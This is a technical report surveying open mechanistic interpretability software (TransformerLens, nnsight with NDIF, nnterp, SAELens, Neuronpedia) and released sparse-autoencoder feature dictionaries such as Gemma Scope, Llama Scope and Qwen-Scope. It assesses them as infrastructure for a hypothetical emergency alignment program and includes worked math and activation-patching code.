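# Open interpretability software and released feature dictionaries as infrastructure for an emergency alignment program

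## What do these tools do, and what would an emergency program need from them?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an engineer tries to recover readable source code from machine code alone. Since about 2022, researchers have built a shared set of free tools for this work. Some are libraries that expose a model's internal numbers, and others break those numbers into more readable parts. Several groups have published large collections of these parts, and a website lets people browse them.

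Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, hope that these tools will eventually show whether a model is deceiving its users. If a government or a group of companies decided it had a year or two to reach that goal, it would start with the software that already existed.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers, the embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token that could come next. An activation is any vector the model computes at one layer and one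 token position.

Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running vector and does not overwrite what was there. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. If we leave out the normalization steps of real models, layer $\ell$ does the following at each position:

$$r_{\text{mid}} = r_\ell + \text{Attention}(r_\ell), \qquad r_{\ell+1} = r_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(r_{\text{mid}})$$

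The residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of everything earlier layers added, and a researcher can ask how much any one layer contributed. The attention term also draws on the residual streams of earlier tokens.

Reading the numbers in a model's residual stream directly reveals little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix attached to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single coordinate has to mean anything. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features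 with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual explanation of how this can work, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network represents far more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the same space.

### Hooks and interventions

A hook is code that a researcher attaches to a point inside the model. PyTorch, the framework in which most open-weight models run, has hooks built in. After a module computes its output, PyTorch calls the hook, and any value the hook returns replaces that output. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that the library gives every hook point a name, so a researcher can request the residual stream after the sixth layer without searching through the model's code.

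Researchers want to change activations as well as read them, because reading gives only correlations. If an activation is high whenever a model writes something false, it might cause the falsehood or be a by-product. To find out, the researcher performs an intervention, changing the activation during a run and observing the effect on the output. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The prompt is "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in one MLP layer to 10 at the last token makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

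*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) divides interventions into noising and denoising. Noising, or ablation, removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures how the output changes. Denoising, often called activation patching, copies an activation saved from one run into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation copied in. If the answer switches from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to carry the information.

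Ablation tests whether the model depends on a component, and patching tests whether the component suffices, so they can give different results for the same component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds this into its definition of a circuit, a small subgraph of internal variables that suffices to reproduce a behavior "under specified interventions", and treats that condition as essential. A tool that only reads activations, or can write to them at only a few points, therefore prevents researchers from running some of these experiments.

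### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small separate network, and training it leaves the language model itself alone. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, the SAE computes $M$ feature values, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

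ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active, plus a constant. The whole set of learned features is the feature dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0$$

where the left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, $\|f\|_0$ (the "L0") is the number of features that are not zero, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each active feature.

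A toy case with two dimensions and three features illustrates the trade-off. Let $x = (2, 1)$, let the encoder rows be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and let the biases be $0$, $-1.5$ and $0$. The three values before the ReLU are $2$, $-0.5$ and $-2$, so only feature 1 fires, with value 2. If its decoder direction is $(1, 0)$ and the decoder bias is zero, the reconstruction is $(2, 0)$. The error $(0, 1)$ has squared length 1, which is a fifth of the squared length of $x$. The loss is $1 + \lambda$.

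If we raise feature 2's bias to zero and give it the decoder direction $(0, 1)$, it fires with value 1, the reconstruction is perfect, and the loss is $2\lambda$. The lossy version has a lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.

Counting active features is awkward to optimize because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the count, so gradient descent gets no signal. Early SAEs therefore penalized the sum of the feature values (L1). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) instead kept the L0 penalty, approximated the missing gradient, and replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which passes a value through unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. In the toy case, the bias of $-1.5$ sets weak inputs to zero but also subtracts 1.5 from strong ones. Replacing the bias with a threshold of 1.5 would still set weak inputs to zero but leave strong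 ones unchanged.

The lost fifth is harmless if no later layer uses the second coordinate and serious if one does, but the squared error is the same in both cases. Researchers therefore also splice the reconstruction into the running model and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become. The two measures do not always improve together. In SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, He and colleagues found that a target of 160 active features rather than 80 made little difference to the share of variance explained but generally brought the model's predictions closer to those of the unmodified model.

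The training loss doesn't reward meaning, either. A feature is a direction that helped with reconstruction under a sparsity constraint, and a person still has to read the texts on which it fires and decide what it represents, if anything. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this by hand for 50 random SAE features from a model with 410 million parameters. They saw a clear pattern in 38, a possible one in 8, and none in 4. Lieberum and colleagues call a learned direction a "latent" so that readers don't mistake it for a concept the model is known to use, but most of the field uses "feature" for both.

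A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE only describes a vector at one point.

Transcoders make it easier to follow influence from layer to layer. Dunefsky and colleagues show that, along the direct path through the residual stream, an earlier transcoder feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is fixed, so only the activation depends on the prompt. An attribution graph shows these influences, and the output they lead to, for a single prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces these graphs for popular open-weight models, with the caveat that they only partially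 reveal the model's steps.

Researchers can also use dictionaries to intervene on a model. They change the feature values from $z$ to $z'$ and add $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the model's own vector, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does with transcoders. In the toy case, raising feature 1 from 2 to 5 adds $(3, 0)$, which moves the activation from $(2, 1)$ to $(5, 1)$. The second coordinate, which the SAE failed to reconstruct, is unchanged.

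### Four layers of software

The open tools fall into four layers: model access, dictionary training and loading, released dictionaries, and hosting and browsing.

TransformerLens is the best-known library for model access. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding the open tools for independent research frustratingly poor. He credits Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, as the inspiration for its core features. The main alternative is nnsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, mostly at Northeastern University, presented it in 2024 together with NDIF, a shared service that runs experiments on large models remotely.

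SAELens (Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, 2024) trains dictionaries and loads ones trained by others. It accepts activations from any source, as long as the vectors have the right width.

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, is the landmark among released feature dictionaries. Building it took Lieberum and colleagues more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, and they saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The dictionaries are worth sharing because few academic groups could repeat that work.

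Neuronpedia hosts and displays the dictionaries. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it was for a while a pixel-art game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Its focus shifted to supporting researchers in early 2024, and its code was released in March 2025. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now describes it as a public database of features, activations and attribution graphs, with tools that let users test them without their own GPU.

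A session can use all four layers of this infrastructure. A researcher loads Gemma 2 2B in TransformerLens and saves the residual stream at layer 12, which is 2,304 numbers wide. SAELens fetches the Gemma Scope dictionary for that layer and computes which of its roughly 16,000 features are active. The researcher then looks those features up on Neuronpedia to see which other texts activate them.

### What an emergency program would ask of them

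An emergency program, for now hypothetical, would be a large, well-funded alignment research effort working against a short deadline, perhaps like Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include the UK AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, roughly £450,000 each. In the United States, DARPA (2026) lists interpretability among the three research areas of AI Forge, a program that is meant to give university researchers frontier-scale computing power and models. The argument for something bigger and faster is that there may be little time. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies claimed that those companies are close to fully automating AI research and asked the US government to build the capacity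 to pace it.

An emergency program would have plenty of money and staff, which changes what counts as a good tool. A doctoral student can wait a month for a library to support a new model, or write to its author when something breaks, but hundreds of people on a deadline cannot. If a tool failed one of the eight tests below, the program could sometimes fix the problem fairly quickly by spending money, as with poor documentation. It is much less clear that money could make a tool useful.

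- Model coverage: whether the tool runs on the models that matter. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%.
- Correct outputs: whether the activations match those of the original model. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, the announcement of Neuronpedia's own model-access engine, reports that checks on more than 50 models turned up several wrong outputs in other engines.
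- Speed at scale: whether experiments still run at a tolerable pace when the model no longer fits on one machine. A model of 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory.
- Maintenance: whether someone fixes bugs and adds new architectures promptly, and how many people could do it if that person left.
- Documentation: whether a competent engineer who is new to the field can use the tool without its author's help. When Neuronpedia opened its code, Lin named poor documentation and structure as the biggest risk.
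- Interoperability: whether a dictionary trained with one library works on activations from another, and whether both mean the same point in the model by the same name.
- Usefulness of results: whether the dictionaries reveal things about a model that cheaper methods miss. Lieberum and colleagues themselves called SAEs "an immature technique" and noted that researchers had no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.
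- Fitness for closed models: whether a company could run the tool on a model whose parameters it will not release, behind its own security and on its own serving software.

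## How do TransformerLens and nnsight read and change a model's internals?

Most researchers get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files and publishes `transformers`, a Python library for running them. The library has separate code for each model family, or architecture, and the names of a model's parts differ between families. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. A researcher who wants to read the residual stream after a given layer therefore has to write a different line of code for each family.

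TransformerLens originally rewrote every model in one standard form, while nnsight let researchers read and change a model's internals through its original code. TransformerLens stopped rewriting models in April 2026, so comparisons from before then no longer describe it correctly.

### HookedTransformer

In versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens, the HookedTransformer class held one general implementation of a transformer. The library loaded a model's weights from Hugging Face, rearranged them to fit this implementation and ran the model in it. According to an early tutorial, the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, more than 40 GPT-style models were available in this form. All of them had the same hook points under the same names, so code written for GPT-2 also ran on the others.

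The drawback was that somebody had to reimplement each new architecture. Larson (2026) calls this the biggest pain point of older versions in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of the current major version. Support for new models lagged, requests piled up, and version 2.0 covered only about two dozen model families. Any difference between the reimplemented model and the original was also a possible bug, and these were hard to notice because a model with a slightly wrong normalization step may still write fluent text. A researcher could spend weeks explaining a computation that the original model doesn't perform.

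### TransformerBridge and its adapters

TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026. Its new class, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's own code and wraps it in the library's existing interface. An architecture adapter now handles the differences between model families, and writing an adapter takes much less work than writing a whole model.

According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, when a researcher loads a model, the bridge fetches the model, its configuration and its tokenizer from Hugging Face and selects the adapter for that architecture. It translates configuration fields, such as the number of layers and the width of the residual stream, into TransformerLens' terms. The adapter maps each Hugging Face module to a role: embedding, normalization, attention, MLP, or block (one whole layer). The bridge then attaches hook points with uniform names to those modules.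 For example, the hook point for the residual stream leaving layer 8 is `blocks.8.hook_out`, whatever Hugging Face calls the layer.

Some adapters have to do more than rename a model's parts. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token, and researchers often want to change only one of them. GPT-2's code computes all three for all heads in a single multiplication, which produces one vector of 2,304 numbers per token in the smallest GPT-2. The bridge splits this vector into three sets of 768 and divides each set among the 12 heads, so a hook can change one head's values without changing its queries or keys.

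The bridge also requires the slower "eager" form of attention, according to the entry on the Apertus models in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. Faster attention routines don't store the full table of how much each token attends to each other token, so a hook couldn't read it.

Larson's change doesn't remove the old risk entirely, because the bridge still has its own version of some attention steps. One fix in the project's code repository, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, corrected the bridge's version of the compressed attention in DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7-Flash. It had applied the position information in the wrong arrangement, so its results differed from the original's by about 0.005. But such errors can now occur only in the few places where the bridge recomputes something, whereas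 HookedTransformer recomputed everything.

HookedTransformer could start a run in the middle of the model from a saved activation, but the bridge can't. Hugging Face's code controls the bridge's loop over layers, and according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, starting partway would require fragile changes to that code. A researcher who patches every layer in turn therefore needs about twice as much computation with the bridge, because each run goes through the whole model instead of starting at the patched layer, which is on average halfway through.

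### What the 9,000 supported models are

Larson announced that TransformerLens supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. The 48 architectures are those with an adapter. The 9,000 models come from an automatic search, described in TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, which reads the configuration file of each model on Hugging Face and lists the model if the architecture named there has an adapter. A model can therefore be listed without anyone having loaded it in TransformerLens.

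TransformerLens verifies models in a separate step. The compatibility table in its *TransformerBridge Models* has columns for a model's status, the quality of the English text it produces and the date it was verified. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*, the checking tool by default takes up to ten unverified models per architecture, starting with the most downloaded. One pass over 48 architectures would cover at most 480 models, about 5% of the list. The maintainers can run further passes, and a library function reports whether a model is supported and whether it has been verified.

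This shortcut is reasonable for most of the list, but less reassuring for the largest models. A fine-tuned copy of Llama runs the same code as Llama, so an adapter that works for one will very probably work for the other. When contributors added MiniMax-M2, which has more than 100 billion parameters, they tested the adapter on a tiny copy with random weights. Its output matched Hugging Face's exactly, but the full-size models went into the registry with a status of zero and a note that they needed verification on big hardware. The same happened with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Testing a tiny copy runs the same code but can't show what goes wrong when a model fills several GPUs, and an emergency program would mostly want models of that size.

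The text-quality score can also be misleading. M2M100, a translation model from Meta, scored 38.6 out of 100 even though its output matched Hugging Face's token for token. The test had left out the marker that specifies the target language.

### What version 3.0 lacked, and later fixes

At launch, the bridge could not split a model across several GPUs, and it had no tested support for quantized models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory. Its support for state-space models was a rough proof of concept. These models, of which Mamba is the best known, use a running state updated at each token instead of attention. Hybrid models combine both kinds of layer.

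The loading gaps closed within a few months. By June 2026, TransformerLens' loading function let researchers set the number of GPUs, which parts of the model go on each device, and a memory limit for each device. To use a quantized model, a researcher loads it with Hugging Face's tools and passes it to the bridge. Over the summer, the maintainers added a test harness for loading on several GPUs and fixed the bugs it exposed. An alignment program could now use the bridge for models that fit on one well-equipped machine.

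Support for state-space models has improved less evenly. TransformerLens' project description still labels Mamba support experimental, though it reports that outputs match Hugging Face's bit for bit and that 81 tests cover the two Mamba adapters. The standard verification suite excludes these models because it checks for components that only transformers have. Contributors have since added FalconMamba and the hybrid Bamba, and fixed a crash when hybrid models generated text.

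Developers now write new adapters quickly, partly because AI systems help. Larson announced in April that he was building a tool that would have Claude, Anthropic's model, draft an adapter from an architecture's Hugging Face name. A later batch in the repository adds at least ten architectures, and Claude Fable 5 is listed as co-author in its notes. These were mostly variations on families the library already covered, so they don't show how long an adapter for a truly new design would take. For a conventional new model, an emergency program could probably expect an adapter in days.

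### How nnsight tracing works

nnsight has no adapters and no fixed list of hook points. The researcher opens a block of code with `model.trace(prompt)` and writes ordinary Python inside it, as if every internal value were already there. Opening the block doesn't run the model by itself. nnsight starts the forward pass and interleaves the researcher's code with it. When the model reaches a layer that the code mentions, the code receives the real activation and can read it or replace it, and the model continues with the result. After the block, only values marked with `.save()` remain.

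Because the code runs alongside the model, its lines have to follow the order of the computation. If a block accesses layer 6 and then layer 2, the model has already computed layer 2 by the time the code tries to access it.

Version 0.8.4 (November 2026) works this way, but the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025 did not. That system replaced Python's basic operations and 217 PyTorch operations with versions that recorded what the researcher wanted done. This produced an intervention graph, a list of operations and the values that pass between them. "Getters" carried values from the model into the experiment, and "setters" carried results back into the model. A rule against loops in the graph prevented impossible requests, such as writing to layer 3 a value that depended on layer 8. nnsight ran the graph only after the block had ended.

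Researchers can store a recorded graph as a JSON text file, compare versions of it and send it to another computer. But while earlier versions of nnsight were recording, a variable that stood for an activation had no value yet, so an ordinary `if` statement couldn't test it. Current versions give the code a real tensor (an array of numbers) once the model has computed the activation, so normal Python logic works.

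### Remote execution on NDIF

To run an nnsight experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a researcher only has to add the argument `remote=True` to the code. The researcher's machine needs only the model's structure, not its weights.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the researcher's machine sends the prompt and the intervention graph to an NDIF server, which passes them to the GPUs that hold the requested model. A very large model, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, is spread over many GPUs. Each GPU receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights. After the run, one GPU group collects the saved values, and the researcher's machine downloads them. NDIF's main hardware is DeltaAI, a computing system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

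Many users share one loaded copy of each model. The graph made this safer because it could contain only known operations and never altered the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's Garcon, which let researchers run arbitrary code, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model. Free-form Python is harder to restrict than the graph, so a program that put many teams on one model would want to check how the current server isolates their work.

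NDIF hosts a selection of models and gives access only to users whom the model's publisher has approved on Hugging Face. NNsight's current example of a remote run uses Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper mentions a pilot program with the 405-billion-parameter version. Both models date from July 2024. A program that wanted newer models on demand could set up its own service, because the server code is free to download.

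To measure the benefit, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts with Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On their own computing node, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the models were already in memory. Communication with the server added a roughly constant delay to each experiment, and remote runs were faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. The local runs included loading the model each time, so a team that keeps its own model loaded would gain much less.

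In another test, NDIF was about as fast as Petals at plain text prediction but much faster at patching. Petals is a system in which volunteers each host some layers of a model, and it has to send the activations to the researcher's machine, wait for the edit and take them back. With 32 prompts of 20 tokens each and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers at two bytes per number, the activations at one layer come to about 10 megabytes. Sending them over the test's 60-megabyte-per-second network would take about 0.17 seconds in each direction. NDIF makes the edit where the model runs and can return one number per prompt.

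### The same experiment in both libraries

Activation patching from an Eiffel Tower sentence into a Colosseum sentence shows how the two interfaces differ. With GPT-2 as the model, the TransformerLens 3 code looks like this:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

def tokens(text):
    return model.to_tokens(text, prepend_bos=False)

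paris, rome = tokens(" Paris")[0, 0], tokens(" Rome")[0, 0]
source = tokens("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of")
target = tokens("The Colosseum is in the city of")

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(source)
saved = cache["blocks.8.hook_out"][:, -1]

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -1] = saved
    return activation

before = model(target)[0, -1]
after = model.run_with_hooks(
    target, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_out", patch)])[0, -1]

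print(before[paris] - before[rome], after[paris] - after[rome])
```

`run_with_cache` runs the Eiffel Tower sentence and stores the activation at every hook point. The code then selects the residual stream after layer 8 at the last token (position -1 in Python). The hook function, `patch`, receives the Colosseum activation, overwrites the last token's vector with the saved one and returns the result. The last line prints how far Paris is ahead of Rome before and after the patch.

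The setting `prepend_bos=False` is there for a fair comparison. By default, TransformerLens puts a start marker before the text, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting place. nnsight's GPT-2 example runs without the marker. The nnsight version is:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
paris, rome = [model.tokenizer.encode(w)[0] for w in (" Paris", " Rome")]
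layer = model.transformer.h[8]

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    saved = layer.output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
    before = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
    layer.output[:, -1] = saved
    after = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()

print(before[paris] - before[rome], after[paris] - after[rome])
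```

Here there is no hook function. The line that replaces the activation sits where the replacement happens, and the next line reads its effect.

Both scripts compare logits, the model's next-token scores before it turns them into probabilities. A difference of $d$ between two logits means that the model considers one token $e^d$ times as likely as the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Paris leads Rome by 4 on the Eiffel Tower sentence and trails by 3 on the Colosseum sentence, and that after the patch it leads by 1.2. The odds of Paris against Rome have gone from about 1 to 20 to about 3.3 to 1. Researchers often express this as the share of the gap that the patch closed:

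$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{target}}}{d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{target}}} = \frac{1.2 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = 0.6$$

A single result like this gives little evidence about where the model looks up the city. The usual next step is to repeat the patch at every layer and token position, which takes 120 runs for 12 layers and 10 positions. This also requires the two sentences to line up token for token. These two don't, so the scripts patch only the last token.

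### What each design makes easy and hard

Both scripts are short, and on a model this small the choice between them is largely a matter of taste, but it matters more in larger experiments. To repeat the TransformerLens version on Llama, a researcher changes the model's name and perhaps the layer number. The bridge can also attach one hook to every point whose name fits a pattern, such as all attention outputs, and it provides each head's queries, keys and values as separate arrays. These features suit circuit research, which often compares hundreds of heads.

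TransformerLens is less convenient for experiments it wasn't designed for. It needs an adapter for the model's architecture, and hooks are available only at the points defined in the library. To collect activations from text the model generates, users have to run the finished text through the model again, one sequence at a time. TransformerLens also has no service like NDIF.

nnsight works with any PyTorch model, including image generators and a network that a researcher designed that morning. It can step into a module's code to reach values between its inputs and outputs, change activations at each step of text generation and compute gradients with respect to any of them. On a single machine it patches about as fast as TransformerLens. An alignment program that expected to study unusual architectures, or to change its mind about which values mattered, would find nnsight easier to live with.

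But nnsight doesn't solve the naming problem, and it exposes researchers directly to changes in Hugging Face's code. In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) describes how version 4.54 of `transformers` changed the output of a Llama or Qwen layer from a tuple, whose first item was the activation array, to the array itself. This changed the effect of code such as `layer.output[0][:, -1] = 0`. When the layer returns a tuple, `[0]` selects the array, and the line sets the last token's vector to zero in every prompt. When the layer returns the array, `[0]` selects the first prompt, and the line sets the last coordinate of every token's vector to zero in that prompt only. Python raises no error, and Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

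TransformerBridge depends on the same Hugging Face code, so such a change can break it too. But one repair to an adapter fixes the problem for everyone who uses that adapter, while nnsight users each have to find it in their own scripts.

### nnterp, a naming layer over nnsight

Clément Dumas, a researcher at École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay, wrote nnterp to give nnsight users the same protection. It is a thin wrapper that renames a model's modules to a common scheme close to Llama's. The layer in the example becomes `model.layers_output[8]` in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and the other families nnterp covers, and this name always refers to the plain array, even if the original code returns a tuple. The original names still work, so a researcher can use plain nnsight at any point.

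nnterp also runs a set of checks each time someone loads a model. It tests whether activations have the expected shape, whether attention weights add up to 1, whether an intervention changes the output, and whether skipping a layer has effects only where it should. These checks caught the `transformers` 4.54 change on the day it came out. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that subtle errors can get past them, for instance when nnterp identifies the wrong module.

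Dumas' paper lists 26 model classes that work, and for any other model the researcher supplies a short table of names. This takes less work than writing a TransformerLens adapter, but it provides fewer features. According to its description, nnterp 1.3.0 does not yet give standard access to queries, keys and values, and it has no helpers for gradients. Accessing attention weights requires the slower eager mode, as in TransformerLens. Because nnterp finds these weights through variable names in Hugging Face's code, renaming a variable there can break access to them. In November 2025, Dumas still listed support for running nnterp remotely on NDIF as future work.

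## Which feature dictionaries have been released, and how soon after their models?

Researchers can often get TransformerLens or nnsight running on a new model within days. Feature dictionaries take longer because each one fits a single place in a single model, so somebody has to train new ones for every new model, layer by layer.

### The size and cost of one dictionary

The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B is 3,584 numbers wide, and the smallest dictionaries that Google DeepMind published for it have 16,384 features. Each feature needs 3,584 encoder weights and 3,584 decoder weights, which makes

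$$2 \times 16{,}384 \times 3{,}584 = 117{,}440{,}512$$

parameters, or about 117 million. Biases and thresholds add only about 36,000. At four bytes per number, the dictionary takes up 470 megabytes and fits easily on a laptop. The widest dictionaries for the same model have about a million features and 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model itself.

The training data takes up far more space. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest dictionaries on activations from 4 billion tokens, which take up about 57 terabytes for one layer's residual stream. They kept the activations on disk because storing them for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as running the model again, and because they could then retrain dictionaries with different settings.

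Training one dictionary is fairly quick. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, a dictionary of 131,072 features took 45 milliseconds for each batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, the 8 billion tokens used for dictionaries of this width would take about 24 hours. A full suite takes much more compute because it repeats this training for every layer, at several places in each layer and at several levels of sparsity.

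### JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka training

Most of the released dictionaries use one of two rules to decide which features are active. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, so the number of active features varies from token to token. TopK keeps the $K$ largest feature values at each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets the developer choose the number of active features directly, but that number is the same for every token, whether it is a comma or an ambiguous name. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number can vary between tokens as long as it averages $K$.

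Matryoshka training addresses a different problem, feature splitting. A wide dictionary may have separate features for dogs, cats and horses, and the sparsity penalty then discourages it from also using a general feature for animals. Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, requires the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without help from the others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \ldots, M\}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

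Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. If $m_1$ is 1,000 and $M$ is 16,000, the first 1,000 features have to reconstruct as much as they can without the others, so they tend to stay general. The other 15,000 can add detail. Matryoshka training can be combined with either activation rule.

### The main suites

Five releases cover many layers of one or more models. K stands for thousand, and dates are those of the dictionaries.

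| Suite | Models | Places covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders for 2B | 16K to 1 million |
| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | 32K and 128K |
| Llama Scope R1 (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Residual stream | 32K |
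| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, all layers | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | 16K to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B, all layers | Residual stream | 32K to 128K |

Gemma Scope is a set of JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. The 2B and 9B models have 68 layers between them, and covering three places per layer at two widths takes 408 dictionaries, the bulk of the main release. Lieberum and colleagues published each of these at several sparsity levels, for a total of more than 2,000. For the 27B model they trained only residual-stream dictionaries, at layers 10, 22 and 34. Google DeepMind (2024) says the work took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries have a permissive CC-BY-4.0 licence, but the Gemma 2 models have a custom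 one, so an alignment program would have to check both.

Llama Scope comes from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai. It uses a modified form of TopK and contains 256 dictionaries, covering 32 layers, four places in each layer and two widths. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope* page gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. It was trained on SlimPajama, a public dataset. Google and Alibaba used private text for their suites, so outsiders can use those dictionaries but can't repeat the training exactly.

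OpenMOSS followed this with a smaller suite for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page dates the suite to February 2025 and lists two variants. One was trained on 400 million tokens of SlimPajama and 400 million of mathematical reasoning, and the other on 800 million tokens of mathematical reasoning alone. Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on 5 to 20 times as much text. The difference suggests that a team can produce a basic set for a specialised model with relatively little training, though probably with some loss of quality.

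Gemma Scope 2 is the largest of the five. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU dictionaries with Matryoshka training for the base and chat versions of five sizes of Gemma 3. The combinations it lists come to 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders per layer, or more than 7,000 dictionaries across all ten models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The licence is again CC-BY-4.0.

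*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Alibaba's suite of 544 dictionaries, which use TopK with 50 or 100 active features. They come in 14 groups, each with one dictionary per layer. Two of the suite's seven models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for instance, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. The method needed little change for these two models because mixtures of experts have an ordinary residual stream.

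Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, which limits what researchers can do with it. They can see which features are present after layer 20, but the suite has no dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs that produced them, and no transcoders for building attribution graphs. He et al. filled part of this gap in June 2026 with dictionaries for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of three Qwen3 models. They used chat versions of the models, which are closer to what people use, and the public FineWeb-Edu dataset.

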